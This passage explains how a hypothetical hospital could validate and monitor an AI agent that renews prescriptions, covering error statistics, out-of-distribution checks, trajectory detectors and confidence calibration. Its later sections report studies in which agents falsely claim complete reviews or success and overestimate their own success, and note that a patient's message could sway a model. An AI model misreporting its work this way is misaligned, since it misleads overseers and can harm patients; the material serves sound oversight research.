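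An agent that orders a blood test in shadow mode never gets a result, so the hospital can't see what the agent would have done next. The trial also can't show whether the agent's actions harm patients, because the agent takes none. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring a more immediate outcome that correlates with the one of interest. For renewals, that could be whether a pharmacist would have refused the prescription. A review led by Adelaide University researchers found huge variation in the methods used for these trials and a lack of clear guidelines, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

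If the agent does well in shadow mode, the hospital can let it prepare real renewals, with a clinician checking every one before release. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes this arrangement for a hypothetical agent that writes clinical notes. Physicians review all its notes at first, the hospital later samples them for accuracy, and software monitors for large edits by physicians as a sign of trouble. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout after shadow deployment, with the criteria for stopping the rollout set in advance.

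In the next stage, the agent releases familiar renewals itself and a clinician checks them all soon afterwards. Patients no longer wait for the check, but some wrong renewals will reach them before anyone notices. This stage makes sense only if the clinician can usually correct an error before the patient takes the medicine, for example by reviewing each evening the renewals the pharmacy will hand out the next day. The agent acts without a full check only after this stage. A clinician still reviews unfamiliar renewals before release, because their error rate is far above the limit.

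The order matters partly because it is difficult to return to silent testing once people depend on a system. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Deciding what counts as an error

In shadow mode, the hospital gets two answers to each request, one from the agent and one from the clinician who handled it. Counting every disagreement as the agent's mistake would overstate its error rate, because sometimes the clinician is wrong. Suppose the clinicians, working unaided, get 1% of familiar renewals wrong, the agent gets 0.5% wrong, and they rarely err on the same request. They would disagree on about 1.5% of requests, so the agent would appear to be far over the limit even though it made half as many errors as the clinicians.

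Agreement between the agent and the clinician can be just as misleading. If the medication list omits a drug that another clinic prescribed, both may approve a dangerous combination.

Experts also disagree with each other. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. Judging a renewal is probably easier, but the hospital should still have two pharmacists assess each case independently, without knowing which answer came from the agent. A third should settle any differences. The pharmacists should also see information that arrived later, such as a call from the patient or a new blood test.

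At such low error rates, the pharmacists have to check most of the agreements as well as the disagreements. Checking only a small sample of the agreements would be less work, but even if they found no errors in 500, the true rate of shared errors could still be as high as 0.6%, which is nearly the entire error limit.

During review before release, the clinician sees the agent's answer first and may accept it too readily, so the review can undercount errors. If clinicians catch 80% of errors and find errors in 0.5% of renewals, the true rate is 0.5% / 0.8, or 0.625%, which is exactly at the limit. The hospital can estimate the share of errors that clinicians catch by having pharmacists recheck a random sample, or by inserting deliberately wrong renewals and making sure that none is released.

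### How many cases are enough

Suppose the pharmacists check n cases and find no errors. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the rate at which a perfect result would still have a 5% chance of occurring. It solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With no errors in 250 cases, the number in the first phase of Utah's trial of automated renewals, the bound is 1.19%. This is almost twice the invented hospital's limit, so that result would not justify letting the agent act alone. With no errors in 1,250 cases, the bound is 0.24%, well below the limit.

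The hospital would need 478 cases without an error to get the bound under 0.625%. But an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 9% chance of making no errors in 478 cases. In 1,250 cases it would make about six, which would give an upper bound of about 0.95%. So the hospital will usually reject an agent that is good enough if it insists on a perfect record, and will need many more cases if it allows for errors.

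If the true rate is p and the limit is L, the number of cases at which the upper bound typically reaches the limit is about

n = 1.645² × p × (1 − p) / (L − p)².

With p = 0.5% and L = 0.625%, this gives about 8,600 cases, or 51 days at 170 a day. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives about 11,000. Either way, the agent has only about an even chance of passing, because it will make more errors than expected about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the formula becomes

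n = [1.645 × √(L(1 − L)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (L − p)².

| To show that the error rate is below | If the true rate is | Cases needed for an 80% chance | Days at 170 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625% | 0.5% | 22,900 | 134 |
| 0.625% | 0.25% | 2,100 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2,000 | 12 |

Showing that an agent's error rate is below the limit takes less than two weeks if the rate is far below it, but more than four months if the rate is just below it. Showing that the unfamiliar cases need review takes much less evidence. At a 4% error rate, the pharmacists would find about ten errors in 250 cases, which is enough to rule out a rate below the limit, and 250 unfamiliar cases arrive in just over eight days.

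The hospital needs the most evidence when the true error rate is close to the limit, but a wrong decision there costs little. If the true error rate on familiar cases were 0.7%, which is above the limit, letting the agent act alone would cost only $1.80 more per case than reviewing. At 1%, the extra cost would be $9 per case, or $1,530 a day. So the hospital might reasonably let the agent act alone once it has shown that the rate is below 1%, then keep checking. This argument is weaker if the $3,000 figure is uncertain or some errors could be fatal, and the longer trial may then be worth it.

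The hospital should fix this number before the trial starts. If a manager looks at the results every day and ends the trial on the first day the upper bound is below the limit, a bad agent has many chances to pass by luck. Some statistical methods allow repeated looks, but they require more cases if the trial runs to the end.

### Subgroups and repeated runs

An agent can perform acceptably on average but badly for one group. Tuttle and colleagues found that the sepsis model's AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. At the same alert threshold, the model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the younger patients without sepsis and 32% of the older ones.

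Suppose 17 of the invented hospital's 170 familiar renewals each day are for patients with poor kidney function, and the agent gets 2% of those wrong. If it gets 0.33% of the others wrong, its overall error rate is still 0.5%. Reviewing those 17 would save $33 each, or $561 a day, more than the hospital gains from letting the agent handle all 170 alone.

Testing every subgroup to the same standard isn't feasible. At 17 cases a day, it would take about 500 days to collect 8,600 cases. If the hospital tested 20 equally safe subgroups with a 5% false alarm rate for each test, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It is better to choose in advance a few subgroups where there is a medical or technical reason to expect trouble, such as kidney disease, patients over 80 or messages in poor English. Those with too few cases can stay under review until there are more.

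Language-model agents can also give different answers to the same request. Running each test request once will give the hospital the right average error rate, but won't show whether the agent always fails on 1 request in 200 or fails on any request 1 time in 200. The hospital could write a rule to exclude requests on which the agent always fails, but couldn't do that for random failures. Running a sample of requests several times would show which kind is more common.

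Repeated runs don't replace new cases, however. Running 250 requests five times gives 1,250 results, but if the agent tends to succeed or fail on the same requests each time, they are worth far fewer than 1,250 separate cases. Statisticians estimate the effective number as

n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where n is the number of requests, k is the number of runs of each, and r is the correlation between runs of the same request. With r = 0.5, the 1,250 results are worth about 417 cases. With r = 1, they are worth only 250, and a perfect record would still leave the upper bound at 1.19%.

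The test also has to match how the agent will run. If the live agent answers each request once, the hospital should average the error rate over all the runs, and not count a request as correct just because one of its five answers was right. If the live agent takes a majority vote of five runs, the hospital should measure the error rate of the majority answer.

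## Checking whether each request lies inside the validated conditions

Software has to check every request against the applicability statement before the agent acts on it. Fixed rules can do most of this checking. Some requests will pass every rule and still look unlike anything the hospital has tested, so the software can also use statistical measures of how unusual the whole case is.

### Fixed rules and missing data

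The rules should run in ordinary software outside the agent, because a patient's message such as "my doctor has already approved this" might sway a language model but can't change the result of comparing a date of birth with a limit. They should run when the request arrives and again just before the agent releases the renewal, because a new blood test or hospital admission may be added to the patient's record in between.

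A rule that checks only that a value is present can pass a bad one. A creatinine result (a blood measure of kidney function) of 80 is normal in micromoles per litre but about 90 times the normal level in milligrams per decilitre. If a laboratory changed its units, the field would still contain a recent number, so the hospital also needs to check the unit and whether the value falls within a plausible range.

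A request can also fall outside the validated conditions because too many values are missing. Suppose the agent reads 20 fields and no validated case lacked more than three of them. A request that lacks six should go to a clinician even if it meets all eight conditions in the statement.

Rules work poorly for combinations of fields, as with the 83-year-old on lithium. A pharmacist could write a rule for that pair, but 20 fields make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, which is too many to write a rule for each.

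### Distance from the validated cases

An old way to catch odd combinations is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the average case while allowing for the way variables move together. It is

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where x holds the values for the new request, μ holds the averages among the validated cases, and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how it varies with the others. For two variables, measured in standard deviations from their averages (z₁ and z₂) and with correlation r, this becomes

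D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose that among the invented hospital's patients, age and kidney function have a correlation of −0.6, because kidneys get weaker with age. One patient is 1.5 standard deviations older than average with kidney function 1.5 below average, which gives D = 1.68. Another is just as old, but has kidney function 1.5 *above* average, which gives D = 3.35. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, only 5% of validated cases have a distance above 2.45, so the second patient would count as outside even though neither value is unusual by itself. (A very healthy old patient may be a safe one to renew for, or the laboratory may have mixed up two samples.)

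The measure's weakness is that it assumes the tested cases cluster around one centre. If the hospital had tested mostly people in their twenties with asthma and people in their seventies with heart disease, a 48-year-old would be close to the average and pass, even though the hospital had tested nobody similar.

Measuring the distance to the *nearest* validated case avoids this. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed such a method for environmental maps, where researchers often predict conditions in places far from any field sample. One global map of soil worms that they discuss covers central Africa without a single sample from there. They first divide each variable by its standard deviation, then multiply it by a weight w for its importance in the model. The distance between cases a and b is

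d(a, b) = √( Σⱼ [wⱼ × (aⱼ − bⱼ) / σⱼ]² ),

and the dissimilarity index of a new case is

DI = (distance to the nearest training case) / (average distance between training cases).

An index of 0 means the new case is identical to one in the training data, and an index above 1 means it is further from its nearest training case than training cases are from each other on average. In an example from Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint of *Predicting into unknown space?*, these distances are 2.46 and 2.29, so the index is 1.07.

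The cut-off comes from cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into parts, or folds, and test a model on each fold after building it from the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index for every training case, using only neighbours from other folds. They remove as outliers any values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile, then take the highest remaining value as the cut-off. For example, if a quarter of the values were below 0.2 and a quarter above 0.4, the cut-off would be the highest value no greater than 0.7. Cases at or below the cut-off are in the "area of applicability", where the cross-validation error should hold on average.

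The preprint's simulation used a slightly different cut-off, the 95th percentile. A model built from 50 sample points across Europe had a cross-validation error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. However, the predictors almost completely determined the outcome, so unfamiliar places were nearly the only source of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship between unfamiliarity and error where the predictors explain less of the outcome, as in most of medicine.

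The invented hospital could use the same method with its validated renewals in place of the training data. A language model doesn't provide weights for how much each field matters, but the preprint suggests that experts could set them, and pharmacists could do that for renewals. The hospital would also have to keep each patient's renewals in the same fold. Otherwise the nearest neighbour of most renewals would be the same patient's renewal from three months earlier, so the cut-off would be tiny and the check would reject almost every new patient.

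The nearest case may also be a fluke. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) point out that the index is the same whether a new case has one neighbour at a given distance or ten. They count the training cases within the cut-off distance, and in their simulations predictions tended to be more accurate where the count was higher. A hospital could require, say, at least 20 similar validated cases before the agent acts alone. This would only prevent the agent from relying on a single old case for a whole group of patients. It would not show that the agent is accurate on that kind of request, since even 100 similar cases without an error leave an upper bound of about 3% on its error rate.

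### Conformal p-values

A distance of 3.35 or an index of 1.07 doesn't show how often an ordinary request would score as high. A conformal p-value does. The hospital picks any score that is higher for stranger requests, such as one of the distances above, and computes it for n reference cases that it did not use to build the score. If k of them score at least as high as the new request, then

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

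If 12 of 999 reference cases are at least as unusual as the new request, p = (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The added 1s count the new request as one of the cases. If the hospital treats requests with p at or below 0.05 as outside the validated conditions, this request goes to a clinician.

The method is attractive because it limits wrongful rejections whatever the shape of the data or the quality of the score. If a new request comes from the same source as the reference cases, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has at most a 5% chance of being among the 50 strangest. The check will therefore wrongly turn away at most 5% of familiar requests on average. The hospital needs enough reference cases, because p can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). With only 99, it could not use a cut-off below 0.01.

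The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar requests. Even a useless score, such as the last digit of the patient's record number, would satisfy it while catching unfamiliar requests almost only by luck. To find out how many a score catches, the hospital must test it on requests it knows to be unfamiliar, such as those that clinicians set aside in shadow mode.

The customary 5% cut-off is also probably too strict for the invented hospital. With it, clinicians unnecessarily review up to 8.5 familiar renewals a day, at a net loss of $3 each, or about $26 a day. A 20% cut-off would raise this loss to $102. But each unfamiliar renewal that the check catches saves $81. If the 20% cut-off caught 27 of the 30 unfamiliar renewals and the 5% cut-off caught 15, the hospital would save an extra $972 a day at an extra cost of $76.50.

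### A sepsis model that can answer "indeterminate"

The fullest medical example of such a check is COMPOSER, a neural network for predicting sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. Every hour, it either gives a risk score or labels the patient "indeterminate". Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues built it using 40 clinical variables and tested it on data from 515,720 patients in the emergency departments and intensive care units of two US hospital systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021).

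It has three modules. The first reduces the weight of old measurements and compresses the data into a shorter list of numbers. A measurement taken δ hours ago gets the weight

2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² δ / 24))),

which is 1 for a fresh result and falls towards 0. The network learns a separate α for each variable, and with α = 1 a day-old result has a weight of 0.54. The second module is the input check. It compares the compressed data with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without, and computes a conformal p-value for each. If both are 0.05 or lower, the answer is "indeterminate". Otherwise the data go to the third module, which calculates the risk of sepsis.

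The check accepted 75% to 86% of the hourly windows, depending on the group of patients. In intensive care, it rejected about a quarter of windows without sepsis, even at the hospital that supplied the training data. This is far more than the 5% that the guarantee might suggest, probably because the researchers did not draw the reference sets at random. They left out cases with too many missing values or badly wrong predictions, so an ordinary patient with many missing values could look unusual by comparison.

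False alarms fell by 77% to 85% relative to simpler models. In intensive care at the second hospital system, an ordinary neural network gave 0.296 false alarms per patient per hour and COMPOSER gave 0.043. For a 20-bed unit, that is a drop from about six an hour to just under one. The input check may not account for the whole drop, because the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's first module. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3% in the same comparison. That is hard to reconcile with 85% fewer false alarms at a similar sensitivity, unless the two measures count alarms differently.

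A check like this could exclude patients the model is meant to find. It rejected windows with sepsis about half as often as windows without it, and in the median group of patients, only 1.1% of those with sepsis had all their sepsis windows rejected. At that rate, a hospital with thousands of septic patients a year would still have dozens whom the model never scored during a sepsis window.

Shashikumar and colleagues are unsure what a clinician should do with an indeterminate result. In an alarm system, it looks the same as a low score because neither triggers an alarm. They suggest separating indeterminate patients with a lot of missing data, who might need more laboratory tests, from the rest. The problem is easier when the result determines an agent's permissions, because "indeterminate" can mean that the agent prepares the renewal and a clinician has to sign it.

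### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

The University of California San Diego later deployed COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where it sent alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%, which was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) lower than the 11.4% predicted by a statistical model of the earlier trend.

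This is better evidence than most clinical AI has, but it can't show that the input check saved lives. The study was not randomised, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. More importantly, it compared the whole system, which included the sepsis predictor, a message to nurses and an agreed set of responses, with no alert at all. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) add in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* that the team also ran education sessions for nurses, and that staff may have responded more diligently because they knew researchers were watching. To measure what the input check contributed, a hospital would have to run COMPOSER with and without it on comparable patients.

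The next version added a language model to address a different problem, the false alarms that are common when COMPOSER's risk score falls between 0.5 and 0.75 (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). For scores in that range, the language model extracts signs and symptoms from the clinical notes, and a calculator uses them to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it. The system gives an alert only if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. In tests on 2,500 emergency visits, this raised the share of alerts that were correct from 22.6% to 52.9% in the earlier group of visits, while the share of sepsis cases detected stayed at about 72%. In a later group, with the system running silently on live data, 58.2% of alerts were correct.

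The new version keeps the conformal module but does not send indeterminate patients to the language model. This helps when the input is familiar and the answer is close to the threshold, so it addresses the system's confidence more than whether the evidence applies. The conformal module checks only the structured data, so an unusual clinical note can still reach the language model.

### When the input is text and a growing history

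COMPOSER reads the same 40 variables every hour, while the renewal agent reads a patient's message, whatever its tools return, and a growing record of its own earlier steps.

Software usually compares texts by converting each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The hospital could compute distances and p-values from these as before. But embeddings mostly reflect topic and wording. "Please renew my 5 mg tablets" and "Please renew my 50 mg tablets" would have very similar embeddings, though confusing them could cause a tenfold overdose. Anything that determines the right answer, such as the drug, the dose or the kidney result, should stay in separate fields where a fixed rule can test it.

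Tool results need their own rules. For example, the adverse-event model should return a number between 0 and 1, and the medication list should name drugs that the hospital's system recognises. These rules have to run each time a tool returns a result, because a request can start inside the validated conditions and then leave them. For instance, the medication list may turn out to include a drug from another clinic that the hospital never tested in combination.

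Checking a request at every step makes a false rejection more likely than checking it once. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of a false rejection, and the steps are independent, the agent will stop at least once in about 40% of familiar requests. In practice the steps aren't independent, because each depends on the ones before. It is better to give each run one score, such as its highest at any step, and use the same scores from validated runs to set a cut-off at which at most 5% of familiar runs will stop wrongly. The agent can still stop early, as soon as any step goes over the cut-off.

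### Detectors for whole runs

Some researchers have built detectors that read an agent's trajectory, the sequence of steps it takes on a task. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, first tried the obvious method of averaging the embeddings of all the steps and looking for outliers. It worked poorly because one bad step in ten barely moves the average. The best result was an F1 score of 0.69. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of anomalies flagged, and 1 is perfect.)

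Advani then trained a small network on 5,752 normal trajectories to judge whether a plan fits its task and whether its steps follow a normal order. The network scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on trajectories that GPT-5 had corrupted by inserting wrong steps. It took 32 milliseconds per trajectory. General language models acting as judges took more than half a second, though the best of them was slightly more accurate. The network's score fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten, where an agent has more chances to go wrong.

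The detector flagged 86% and 92% of the trajectories in two outside collections of real failures. Those collections contain no normal trajectories, so they can't be used to measure its false alarm rate, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. On the corrupted data, it wrongly flagged about 5% of normal trajectories. If the invented hospital got the same rates on its renewals, the detector would flag about 12 requests a day, and two of those would be wrong renewals. That error rate of one in six is far above the limit of 0.625%, so reviewing all 12 would be well worth the money. But this assumes that wrong renewals look as odd as GPT-5's inserted steps, and many probably don't. For example, an agent that approves a renewal from an outdated medication list goes through exactly the same steps as one that uses a current list.

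In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a fault detector on a kind of task that was missing from its training. They trained the detector, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on more than 60,000 trajectories, half of them with a planted fault. The faults were failing the task, taking unnecessary steps, and carrying on when the task was impossible or already finished. The detector also tries to name the first faulty step, so that the agent can go back to just before it and try again.

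| Training data for the detector | F1 on tasks in simulated physical settings | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 0.71 | 11% |
| Four other kinds of task | 0.83 | 38% |
| All five kinds, including this one | 0.84 | 53% |

The detector's ability to recognize that something had gone wrong carried over almost completely to the new kind of task, but its ability to find the faulty step did not. The first result is encouraging for agents that meet new tasks, but only the setting was new. The researchers planted the faults in the same way everywhere, so the detector had already seen these kinds of fault. Going back a step is also of limited use for a renewal, because the agent can't take back a prescription that the patient has already collected. The detector therefore has to run before each action that is hard to reverse.

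Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models of any size can't locate these faults, but the largest they tested had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The general-purpose models that Advani used as judges noticed faults about as well as the specialised detector. A hospital choosing a detector today should test a frontier model on the hospital's own trajectories before training anything.

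### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

All of these checks rely on an agent doing well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this assumption is often false, and that researchers should judge a check by how many *errors* it catches.

Researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector for image classifiers, which they could do because they knew which images came from outside the training distribution. They tested it in 54 scenarios involving new kinds of object, altered images (blurred or brightened, for example) or images that an attacker had modified to cause mistakes. In most scenarios with new kinds of object, which the classifier can't label correctly, the detector still missed more than 7% of all errors because the classifier also got some familiar images wrong. The detector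 did worse on the other two types, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Even the boundary of the validated conditions is unclear. When the researchers brightened a set of test images in steps, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious point at which the images became unfamiliar. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that a case their index rates as very dissimilar does not necessarily have a large error. Its error is unknown, which is reason enough to withhold permission and ask a clinician.

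The figures for the hypothetical hospital show how much a good check helps and how much of the problem remains. In the table, the check is assumed never to reject a familiar renewal.

| Unfamiliar cases caught | Requests the agent handles alone | Error rate on those requests | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 170 | 0.50% | $3,720 |
| 24 of 30 | 176 | 0.62% | $4,206 |
| 15 of 30 | 185 | 0.78% | $4,935 |
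| None | 200 | 1.03% | $6,150 |

Even a perfect check leaves an error rate of 0.5%, because the agent still gets some familiar renewals wrong. If the check misses half of the unfamiliar cases, the rate is about 0.78%, which is above the limit, and the hospital would do better to drop the check and have clinicians review all 200 requests for $4,230. The check has to catch about 79% of the unfamiliar cases to justify letting the agent act alone on every request the check accepts. A hospital should therefore measure the share of unfamiliar cases the check catches before relying on it. It should also measure the error rate on accepted requests, since the permission depends on that rate.

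Guérin and colleagues also suggest that the reference set exclude cases the model got wrong. In their experiments, this raised the share of errors that one simple detector caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms. COMPOSER's developers similarly left out badly wrong predictions. The gain for the renewal agent would probably be small, since only about 1 in 200 familiar cases would be removed, but it makes little sense to treat a request as safe because it resembles one that the agent got wrong.

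### Familiar requests with a new right answer

None of these checks can detect when the correct answer has changed, for example because of a new guideline on a drug combination. The affected requests would still have a small distance, a high p-value and a normal trajectory, so the agent would keep renewing them.

In *Epi-Logic*, Wetzk (2026) describes an agent working within a frame that no longer applies, whose output can remain consistent, plausible and mostly factually correct. Wetzk proposes writing down the conditions under which the frame is valid, in a form that software can test, and specifying what observation would violate each condition. At least one of the signals used to test the conditions must be one that the agent neither produces nor passes on, because an agent with outdated knowledge is a poor judge of whether its knowledge is outdated. The paper is conceptual and reports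 no experiments.

The invented hospital could apply the idea by adding a ninth condition to its applicability statement. The statement would record the date of the prescribing guidelines in force when the hospital validated the agent, and a pharmacist or a separate feed of drug-safety notices would report any change. A notice about one of the 60 drugs would move that drug's renewals to clinicians until the hospital had tested the agent against the new advice. A simple rule could then catch a change that would otherwise be invisible, but only if somebody announces it. If bacteria gradually become resistant to an antibiotic, or a manufacturer changes a tablet's coating and patients absorb the drug differently, there may be no notice for months, and the first sign will be a change in patients' outcomes.

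## Using the agent's own estimate of success

A hospital could also ask the agent how likely it is to get a renewal right. Asking is easy, and the hospital might catch a request that passes every input check but that the agent will get wrong. This only works if the agent gives lower estimates when it is about to fail, and the evidence on that is mostly discouraging.

### How overconfident agents are

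In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks that require changes to several files of real software. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%. Before the work began, a separate agent built on the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. Other agents gave estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and after seeing the finished change.

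After the work, the average estimated chance of success was 73% for GPT, 61% for Claude and 77% for Gemini, which succeeded only 22% of the time. The estimates also barely separated successes from failures, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after it. Seeing the result may even have made them less useful, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Drops in Claude's estimates during the work didn't help identify failures either, because they were slightly larger on tasks it solved (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points).

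The best-calibrated estimates came from telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving a number. Kaddour and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts estimates into groups of similar size and averages the gaps between estimate and reality:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the group) × |average estimate − actual success rate|.

Looking for bugs reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, at about twice the cost per task. Gemini's average estimate was still 40 points too high. Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

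A more capable model may estimate its success more accurately. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. This is partly because a model that usually succeeds has less room to overestimate. The invented hospital's agent gets 99.5% of familiar renewals right, so its average estimate can be at most half a point too high. To be useful there, its estimates must be lower for the 1 renewal in 200 that it gets wrong.

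Agents' reports of what they have done are unreliable too. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review jobs and used the logs to see which files each agent had opened. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left some files unopened. In 80% of those runs, its final report claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

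If software can check a fact, the hospital shouldn't ask the agent about it. For example, a log shows whether the agent opened the kidney result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) suggests that independent checks greatly reduce false reports of success. In simulated customer-service tasks, agents falsely reported success in 44% to 52% of their failures in most settings, but in only 3% where a simulated customer could check the outcome.

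### Better estimates

Data from the whole run can give a better estimate of success than the agent's stated confidence. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) recorded the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, then summarised each run in 48 features, such as how much those probabilities varied within a step and how they changed between steps. A logistic regression turned the features into a chance of success. They tested the method on eight benchmarks. On a set of hard science questions, the ECE fell from 0.45 for the agent's stated confidence to 0.10 for the new method, and the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.71. A few hundred runs were enough to fit the method, but many commercial providers don't give customers the probabilities it needs.

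Another approach is to train the agent to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model state its confidence c at every step, then rewarded each statement according to how the whole task turned out:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. At a true chance of 20%, stating 90% earns 0.35 on average and stating 20% earns 0.84.

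On recorded runs from three simulated environments, this raised the AUC from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. However, in two of the three, a formula using only the step number and output length did at least as well. When the agent trained on live household tasks, its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of that drop came from learning that it usually fails, as its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its ranking also improved somewhat, as the share of steps from successful attempts among the most confident tenth of early steps rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

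A single score can also hide why the agent is unsure. If a patient with two inhalers writes "please renew my inhaler", the agent should ask which one, however good it is at renewals. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents give one score for confidence in the next action and another for how much the request left open. The agent had to ask the user if the second score was 0.5 or higher. Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, with 100 tasks for each combination of model, method and benchmark, and removed key details from half of them. The average F1 for spotting the incomplete requests was 0.68 on the household tasks, compared with 0.39 when agents gave a single confidence score, and 0.46 on the shopping tasks, compared with 0.18.

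Results varied a lot by model, and GPT-5.1 still missed about 90% of the incomplete shopping requests. The extra questions also seemed to distract the agents, since average task success across all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. A hospital could avoid the distraction by asking for the estimate in a separate call, as Kaddour and colleagues did.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A high AUC may only mean that a score separates hard tasks from easy ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the first task and a 90% risk to every attempt at the second uses no information about individual attempts. Its AUC is 0.90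 across both tasks but 0.50 among attempts at the same task.

Early in a run, existing monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing attempts at the same task. Stopping bad runs early saved computing resources only if a monitor's score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Hathidara's training had the same limitation on the household tasks, where the agent got better at predicting which tasks it would fail but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

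An agent's estimate of its success may be more useful at the end of a task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that agents' final stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.85 on difficult research questions, across five models and three benchmarks. Halfway through, no signal they tested exceeded 0.60, partly because the agents kept abandoning one line of search for another. The final AUC of 0.85 is much better than what Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. The type of task may explain the difference, and the 0.85 also combines results from easier and harder questions.

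Recognising hard tasks is still useful for setting permissions, because the hospital has to decide which renewals a clinician should see. But the input check already sends unfamiliar renewals to a clinician, so the hospital should measure how well the agent's estimates identify errors among the familiar ones. An estimate made just before the agent releases a renewal is early enough, because nothing has reached the patient yet.

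### Turning a score into a probability

Suppose the invented agent rates its confidence in each familiar renewal from 1 to 10. The hospital can estimate the error rate at each rating by counting errors among renewals that pharmacists have checked, since a rating of 9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right.

| Agent's rating | Renewals checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,000 | 32 | 0.2% |
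| 9 | 3,000 | 30 | 1.0% |
| 8 or less | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

The overall error rate is still 0.5%, but renewals rated 9 or less have an error rate above the 0.625% limit. Sending these renewals, about 34 a day, to a clinician would save about $880 a day. This example is optimistic, because the agent's ratings have an AUC of about 0.76, higher than any Kaddour and colleagues found. If the ratings were unrelated to errors, the error rate would be 0.5% in every row, and the same reviews would lose $102 a day.

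With fewer cases, the hospital could instead correct the estimates by fitting the line that gives a clinical model's calibration slope, using the agent's stated confidence in place of the predicted risk. Machine learning researchers call this Platt scaling. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's estimates, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But recalibration can't improve a poor ranking. With an AUC of 0.58, the corrected estimates must mostly be close to GPT's overall success rate of 35%, so they are accurate on average but are little help in predicting whether GPT will succeed at a particular task.

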